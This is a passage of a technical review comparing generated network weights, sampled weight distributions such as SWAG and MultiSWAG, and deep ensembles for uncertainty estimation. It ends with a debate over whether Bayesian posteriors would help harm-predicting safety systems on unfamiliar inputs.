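These ResNet-18s may not be new. To save memory, Gupta and colleagues compressed the weights with principal component analysis, which describes each network by its position along the main directions of variation. A hundred networks have at most 99 such directions, so every generated ResNet-18 is a weighted mixture of the training networks. Mixing unaligned networks usually ruins their accuracy, yet the generated networks were almost as accurate without alignment, which suggests that one training network dominated each mixture. In a test on MNIST classifiers,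 the generated networks shared about as many errors with the training networks as noisy copies of the training networks did, although a direct comparison showed that the generated networks differed from the noisy copies.

### A generator that respects neuron order

Piven, Eitan and colleagues (2026), in *Permutation-Equivariant Flow Matching for Alignment-Free Neural Weight Generation*, provide the best evidence so far of generated networks that are both accurate and new. Their generator represents a network as a graph, with neurons as nodes and weights as connections, and applies the same rules to every neuron in a layer. Reordering the input network's neurons therefore reorders the predicted velocities in the same way. They proved that, with this property, aligning the collection does not change the expected training loss. In an MNIST test, accuracy was 94.4% without alignment and 94.3%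 with it.

They trained it on 10,000 MNIST classifiers and 50,000 small CIFAR-10 classifiers, each trained from different starting weights. The table gives results for single CIFAR-10 networks. Error overlap and weight similarity compare each network with the most similar training network, and a weight similarity of 1 means that the aligned weights point in the same direction.

| Source of the network | Accuracy | Error overlap | Weight similarity |
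|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 79.6% | 0.61 | 0.61 |
| Training network with added noise | 74.8% | 0.61 | 0.995 |
| SANE, an autoencoder method | 72.9% | 0.56 | 0.98 |
| Piven and colleagues | 75.3% | 0.53 | 0.63 |

The noisy copies are about as accurate as the generated networks, but their weights are almost identical to those of a network in the training collection. The generated networks are about as far from the collection as a newly trained network would be. They also differ from one another to a similar degree, so the generator doesn't keep producing the same few networks.

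Piven and colleagues also tested DeepWeightFlow on their own collections. Trained on the 10,000 MNIST classifiers, it generated networks with 10.9% accuracy without alignment and 72.9% with it, far below the 96% that Gupta and colleagues had reached with only 100 training networks. On a third task, Piven and colleagues varied the size of the collection. With small collections, DeepWeightFlow generated accurate networks, but they were nearly identical to training networks. With larger collections, copying was harder, and the results showed how little DeepWeightFlow had learned about the distribution.

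Networks from the new generator are still less accurate than ordinarily trained ones. Their error rate was 24.7% on CIFAR-10, compared with 20.4% for ordinary training, and 5.6% on MNIST, compared with 4.1%. Part of any disagreement among the generated networks must therefore come from errors that ordinary training would have avoided. The generated networks' results include a refinement step that adds noise to each network and reruns the end of the flow ten times. Without this step, their error rate on CIFAR-10 was 27.9%. The comparison doesn't test their pooled predictions or whether their disagreement can be used to detect mistakes.

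### What a generator adds to a deep ensemble

A collection of separately trained networks is already a deep ensemble. There is no evidence that a generator can learn the distribution of their weights from only five or ten networks. A collection of 50,000 has more members than most users could run, and each is more accurate than a generated network.

Piven and colleagues report that training one CIFAR-10 classifier took 86 seconds and generating one took 25. If each training run occupied one processor, training the collection took about 1,190 processor-hours, and training the generator took another 480. Generating a network instead of training it saves 61 seconds, so a user would have to generate about 99,000 further networks to recover the total. Saving storage is a better reason to use the generator, which has 77 million weights compared with the collection's 970 million.

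Even a perfect generator would reproduce only the variation among the networks it was trained on, along with any errors they all share. Sampling more networks from it could make the measured spread more precise, but would not reveal any new source of uncertainty.

A generator could be more useful if it produced members for a network that nobody has trained. Piven and colleagues trained one generator on 100,000 networks for 20 tabular tasks, and its networks had a mean accuracy of 82.2%, compared with 83.2% for the originals. Generated networks with hidden layers half as wide as any in the collection for the same task had an accuracy of 79.0%, and those with layers one and a half times as wide had an accuracy of 82.4%. A deep ensemble would need new training runs for each width. Piven and colleagues have not tested the generator on tasks outside its collection. Its members would then have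 to reflect the uncertainty left by a new data set, and the generator would have no networks trained on that data set to learn from.

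## Is sampling from one distribution as good as training several networks?

A deep ensemble of ten networks takes ten training runs. One learned weight distribution can supply ten networks after a single run, but they are much more alike than separately trained ones. Whether the reduction in training is worthwhile depends on the method's other drawbacks and on how much the extra networks improve the pooled prediction.

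### The cost of ten members

The table uses the earlier example of a network with 10 million weights, each stored in four bytes. The last row shows MultiSWAG, explained below, with two trained networks and five networks sampled around each.

| Method | Training | Storage | Computation per prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deep ensemble | 10 runs | 400 MB | 10 passes |
| Dropout | 1 run | 40 MB | 10 passes |
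| IVON | 1 run, up to a fifth longer | 80 MB | 10 passes |
| SWAG, 20 stored deviations | 1 run and some further passes through the data | 880 MB | 10 passes |
| Laplace, last layer only | 1 run and the fit | 440 MB | 1 pass and 9 more final layers |
| MultiSWAG | 2 runs and some further passes through the data | 1,760 MB | 10 passes |

Sampling mainly saves computation during training. Ten complete networks need ten passes per input whether their weights were sampled or trained separately, and only the last-layer method avoids this. Sampled ensembles also tend to be larger. An ensemble of 64 sampled networks, which Shen and colleagues used for IVON, takes about 13 times as much computation per prediction as a deep ensemble of five.

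Tuning a weight distribution can take as much training as several networks. In *On Local Posterior Structure in Deep Ensembles*, Jordahn, Jensen and colleagues (2025) fitted SWAG to image classifiers that had trained for up to 100 passes through the data. Each fit took another 100 passes, and they tried 21 learning rates per network. One tuned distribution therefore took about as much training as 22 networks. For a larger classifier, with shorter fits, it took about as much as 3.6 networks. A user who already knows a good learning rate avoids most of this extra training. The researchers also stored up to 100 deviations per network. For the example network, these would take up about 4 GB, as much as a hundred trained networks.

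According to *Uncertainty Quantification for Flow-Based Generalist Robot Policies* (2026), fitting the distribution to sample from, a last-layer Laplace approximation, took about five hours per trained network on one graphics card for a robot controller with 550 million weights. Training a two-member ensemble was faster, and its uncertainty scores were much better calibrated than those from an ensemble of one trained and one sampled network.

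The same budget could also go toward training a single larger network. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues pooled two language models with 371 million weights each. The pair's loss was 0.0056 nats per byte lower than that of a 759-million-weight model trained on the same amount of text. But the pair only tied with a 598-million-weight model trained on more text with the same total compute. On specialised text such as chess games and music notation, where members disagree more, many ensembles beat a single model with the same budget.

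### Shared errors around one solution

The main argument against sampling around one trained network is that the members share most of their training history, and so most of their mistakes. Suppose each member's error has variance 1 and the errors of any two members have correlation ρ. The error of the average of M members then has variance

ρ + (1 − ρ)/M.

Two members with a correlation of 0.5 reduce the variance to 0.75, which is lower than the 0.90 that a thousand members reach with a correlation of 0.9.

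Wilson and Izmailov (2020) argued in *Bayesian Deep Learning and a Probabilistic Perspective of Generalization* that predictions vary little within a basin, one of the regions of low loss that different training runs reach, and a great deal between basins. Further draws from the same basin are therefore largely redundant. They tested this on a one-dimensional problem, using 200 chains of Hamiltonian Monte Carlo to compute nearly exact predictions. As they added networks to a deep ensemble, its predictions quickly approached this reference. When they instead drew networks from a diagonal Gaussian learned by variational inference, more draws hardly changed the distance from the reference, and the predictions were far too confident between the clusters of data.

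Paths of low loss often connect the solutions of different runs, as Wilson and Izmailov acknowledge, so basins are not completely separate. But a Gaussian around one solution doesn't follow these paths. Ensembles of checkpoints saved during a single run have the same limitation. *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* (2025) describes them as samples from within one basin and suggests combining them with separate runs.

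### Late branching

Ravanbakhsh and colleagues measured the effect of shared history in November 2026. They saved their small character-level models partway through training and continued from each saved copy several times, with the remaining text in different orders. They then compared the spread of these branches with that of models trained separately from the start. If b is the amount of training before the branches separate and T is the total, the share of spread lost is approximately

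0.857 (b/T)^0.445.

The table applies this formula to an ensemble of ten. The training column counts the shared part once and the rest ten times.

| Training in common | Training runs for ten members | Spread kept |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 10.0 | 92% |
| 12.5% | 8.9 | 66% |
| 50% | 5.5 | 37% |
| 62.5% | 4.4 | 30% |
| 90% | 1.9 | 18% |

These figures make late branching look like a poor bargain. With the pooling rule that Ravanbakhsh and colleagues use, M members reduce the average member's loss by a fraction 1 − 1/M of the spread that a very large ensemble would have. Ten branches that separate halfway therefore gain 0.9 × 37%, or 33%, of the full spread of separate networks. Two separate networks gain 50% of it with two training runs instead of 5.5. (This assumes that branches and separate networks are equally accurate on their own.)

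The last row is an extrapolation, since the latest branches in the experiment separated after 62.5% of training. The formula must also fail near the end of training, because networks that share all their training are identical and lose all the spread, whereas the formula gives a loss of only 86%. Very late branches probably keep even less spread than the formula predicts.

Ravanbakhsh and colleagues conclude that methods such as SWAG, which use only the last part of one training run, are likely to miss much of the variety among separate runs, though they didn't test SWAG.

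Low-rank adapters lost more of the spread. Pairs of adapters trained from the 62.5% checkpoint had a quarter to half the spread of full branches from the same checkpoint, or roughly 8% to 15% of the spread of separate networks. Even adapters with a rank of half the network's width had less than half the spread of full branches. The methods of Shi and colleagues and Cong and colleagues, which sample the weights of a single adapter, also leave the pretrained weights fixed.

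In 2026, however, Mühlematter and colleagues reported good diversity and calibration for adapter ensembles in classification. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues point out that the baseline in that study was ordinary fine-tuning of one shared pretrained model, not separate pretraining. Both findings can be right, because an adapter ensemble can capture the uncertainty left by the fine-tuning data while missing the uncertainty left by the pretraining data.

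### MultiSWAG

MultiSWAG, which Wilson and Izmailov proposed, is a compromise. It trains K networks separately, fits a SWAG distribution around each, and combines them:

q(w) = (1/K) Σ_k N(w̄_k, Σ_k).

To draw a member, MultiSWAG picks one of the K networks at random and then samples from its Gaussian, so members differ both between basins and within them. Wilson and Izmailov say that training takes no longer than for a deep ensemble of K networks. Prediction took 20 times as much computation, however, because they drew 20 members around each network. MultiSWAG had a much lower log loss than a deep ensemble on strongly blurred CIFAR-10 photographs, but on mildly blurred ones it helped mainly when K was small.

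Jordahn and colleagues tested the idea more widely. They trained 30 networks for each combination of task and architecture, formed random ensembles of up to 20 of them, and compared these plain ensembles with mixtures that drew 200 members in total. The table shows the log loss of the pooled predictions on ordinary test data. The CIFAR-10 results are for the larger of two networks, and the last two columns are for a small transformer that classifies film-review sentences as positive or negative.

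| Networks trained | CIFAR-10, plain | CIFAR-10, MultiSWAG | CIFAR-100, plain | CIFAR-100, MultiSWAG | Reviews, plain | Reviews, MultiSWAG |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.215 | 0.146 | 1.022 | 0.960 | 0.412 | 0.401 |
| 2 | 0.161 | 0.136 | 0.885 | 0.863 | 0.397 | 0.398 |
| 5 | 0.134 | 0.130 | 0.799 | 0.802 | 0.393 | 0.397 |
| 10 | 0.125 | 0.128 | 0.770 | 0.782 | 0.389 | 0.396 |
| 20 | 0.120 | 0.127 | 0.755 | 0.772 | 0.388 | 0.397 |

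Sampling around each network helped with one or two networks but made the log loss slightly worse with ten or more. A likely cause is that pooling makes predictions less confident. Jordahn and colleagues tuned each SWAG distribution to be well calibrated on its own, so pooling many of them makes the combined predictions underconfident. On CIFAR-100, MultiSWAG's calibration error rose from 0.020 with one network to 0.079 with 20. Narrowing all the Gaussians by a common factor improved the log loss in nearly every case they tried. Too few draws can't explain the worse log loss, because results had stopped improving by 200 draws.

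Some of MultiSWAG's benefit may also come from moving the centre rather than from sampling. An ensemble of the centres alone, which Wilson and Izmailov call MultiSWA, needs no more computation to make a prediction than a deep ensemble does. With 20 of the smaller CIFAR-10 networks, the log loss was 0.134 for MultiSWA, 0.139 for the deep ensemble and 0.143 for MultiSWAG.

The mixtures remained slightly better at detecting out-of-distribution inputs, even with 10 or 20 networks. Jordahn and colleagues recommend a last-layer Laplace approximation for users with little memory at prediction time, and a plain deep ensemble for everyone else.

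### Cases where one distribution keeps up

In the same experiments, the pooled draws from one SWAG distribution had a lower log loss on CIFAR-10 than two separately trained networks (0.146 against 0.161), but a higher one than five (0.134). On CIFAR-100, the pooled draws from one SWAG distribution had an accuracy of 74.4%, compared with 73.6% for a single network, 76.1% for two networks and 78.2% for five.

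A well-designed distribution can also beat a larger ensemble on some measures. Fadel and colleagues compared their method, VIKING, with a deep ensemble of five networks at a similar training budget. VIKING was better calibrated, but the ensemble had the best predictive performance. HyperDM and the projected posterior also matched or beat ensembles of ten networks on some tasks. *On the Interplay of Priors and Overparametrization in Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors* (2026) reports that Markov chain sampling does well too. However, the chains of a Langevin ensemble start from separately trained networks, so that method still requires several training runs.

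The advantage of deep ensembles may also be smaller than it looks. Gillis and Trappenberg cite work by Rahaman and Thiery showing that it shrinks once each network is properly calibrated, and recommend comparing methods at equal compute.

In other cases, sampling did not improve on the learned distribution's point estimate. *How Well Do Prior-Data Fitted Networks Amortize Bayesian Inference?* (2026) applied IVON to transformers that classify the rows of a table after reading labelled examples. The results are averages over 170 data sets and include those for a single sampled network.

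| Smallest model | Accuracy | Log loss |
|---|---|---|
| Centre of the distribution | 80.73% | 0.446 |
| One sampled member | 80.35% | 0.456 |
| 64 members, pooled | 80.72% | 0.449 |

For these models, a single sampled network was only slightly less accurate than the network at the centre of the distribution. Pooling 64 sampled networks made up the difference but went no further, so running 64 passes instead of one gave no gain in accuracy over the central network.

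When a second training run is too expensive, the realistic alternative to sampling is a single model rather than a deep ensemble. A user who has downloaded a large language model, for example, can sample an adapter or the last layer but can't repeat the pretraining. Sampling can do well against the single model. In the adapter experiment of Shi and colleagues, it greatly improved calibration and hardly changed the pooled accuracy. Another option is to pool models that other people have trained, as Ravanbakhsh and colleagues did with Qwen2.5 and Qwen3, whose vocabularies match. Such models differ in far more than an adapter, but running two large models takes twice the computation.

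### Are deep ensembles draws from a posterior?

Wilson and Izmailov argued that deep ensembles, which the comparison so far has treated as an alternative to Bayesian methods, can themselves be seen as approximately Bayesian. They reasoned that the purpose of a posterior is to average predictions, and that a few good networks from different basins can approximate this average better than many accurate posterior samples from one basin.

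*Deep Ensembles Secretly Perform Empirical Bayes* (Loaiza-Ganem, Villecroze and Wang, 2025) proved that a deep ensemble can be an exact posterior under empirical Bayes, which learns the prior from the data instead of fixing it in advance.

1. Choose the prior that gives the training data the highest probability p(D). This probability is the average of the likelihood over the prior.
2. If any prior is allowed, the best ones put all their mass on weights that reach the highest possible likelihood.
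3. All those weights have the same likelihood, so Bayes' rule has no reason to favour any of them, and the posterior equals the prior.

If every network in an ensemble reaches the maximum likelihood, a prior that puts equal mass on each network satisfies these conditions, and averaging the networks' predictions is exact Bayesian averaging.

However, the result gives little support to the ensemble's uncertainty estimates. A prior with all its mass on one of the networks satisfies the same conditions, so the theorem justifies using a single network as well as it justifies using ten. In the one-weight model with measurements 1, 2 and 3, only a slope of 2 maximises the likelihood. The learned prior and its posterior therefore have no spread, while the posterior from the original fixed prior has a standard deviation of 0.5. Real training runs also rarely reach the exact maximum, especially with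 weight decay or early stopping.

Zanger, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *On the Equivalence of Random Network Distillation, Deep Ensembles, and Bayesian Inference*, reached a different answer for a prior fixed in advance. They studied infinitely wide networks, whose training follows exactly solvable linear equations. The functions that an ensemble of these networks computes after training have a Gaussian distribution, but in general this distribution isn't the posterior of any fixed prior of the usual form.

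A case with one noiseless training point shows how gradient descent can differ from Bayes' rule. Suppose the untrained networks' outputs have variance 1 at both the training input and a new input, and covariance 0.5 between the two. Training corrects each network's error at the training input and moves its output at the new input by a fraction a of that correction. The variance at the new input is then 1 + a² − 2a × 0.5. Bayes' rule, with the untrained networks as the prior, gives a = 0.5 and a variance of 0.75. With gradient descent, a depends on how similarly the weights affect the two outputs, and may be 0.8, which gives a variance of 0.84. The ensemble's variance would then be somewhat too high, although its spread would be qualitatively right.

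The same paper links ensembles to random network distillation, a method of detecting unfamiliar inputs that takes little compute. The method trains one network to match the outputs of another, which has fixed random weights, on the training inputs. The squared difference between their outputs then serves as a novelty score. Zanger and colleagues proved that, for infinitely wide networks, half the expected score equals the variance of a deep ensemble. Both measure how far random initial functions still differ after training has removed their differences at the training inputs. If the two networks have K outputs each, half the score averaged over those outputs has the same distribution as the variance of K + 1 separate networks.

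They also designed a different target network for which the errors follow the exact Bayesian posterior, and used it to draw independent posterior samples of predictions. This exactness relies on infinitely wide networks, and networks of this kind don't learn new features. That is also why outputs that share all their hidden layers can behave like separate networks. Ordinary networks do learn features, so the two-network shortcut may work less well for them.

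### The debate over unfamiliar inputs

People on AI alignment forums have debated whether a Bayesian posterior would catch errors that an ordinary ensemble misses. They were discussing a proposal by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio to use Bayesian methods to make AI systems safer. A typical application is a system that predicts whether an action would cause harm, including in situations unlike its training data.

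Supporters argue that a posterior also includes unlikely hypotheses. A user could block an action if hypotheses with a total probability of only 1% predicted harm, and could change that threshold to suit the situation. An ensemble of ten networks is too small for this. If 1% of the networks in the posterior predict harm, ten independent draws miss all of them 90% of the time, while a thousand draws miss them less than once in 20,000 times. This favors methods that need little compute per draw, but only if the draws come from the whole posterior, because a thousand draws around one solution may contain none of the networks that predict harm.

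Sceptics reply that Bayes' rule guarantees nothing about unfamiliar inputs, because the answers there depend on the prior. With the usual priors over network weights, the posterior probably contains many networks that rely on the same misleading pattern as the trained ones, for example by using grass to recognise dogs. If another prior would avoid the pattern, one could also build that prior into the training of ordinary networks. Sceptics add that very low thresholds may be useless, because in almost every case some hypotheses in the posterior would predict harm for irrelevant reasons.

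Supporters answer that a posterior might need less computation than a huge ensemble, make guarantees easier to prove, or allow an interpretable prior. Sceptics think that only interpretability would make a large difference, and that an ensemble of interpretable models would also be interpretable.

The experiments in earlier sections partly support each side. In Young's hidden coin experiment, separately trained networks give the same answer, whereas networks sampled faithfully from the posterior would not. On CIFAR-10, the near-exact samples of Izmailov and colleagues were better than a deep ensemble at detecting photographs of house numbers but less accurate on corrupted images. Neither experiment tested a harm predictor. One suggestion from the forums is to keep a large network fixed and apply Bayesian methods only to a small classifier that takes the network's internal signals as input,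 which would make such a test computationally feasible. The result would show whether a posterior over the classifier's weights catches more errors than an ensemble of such classifiers, but not whether the large network's signals contain the information needed to recognise the harm.
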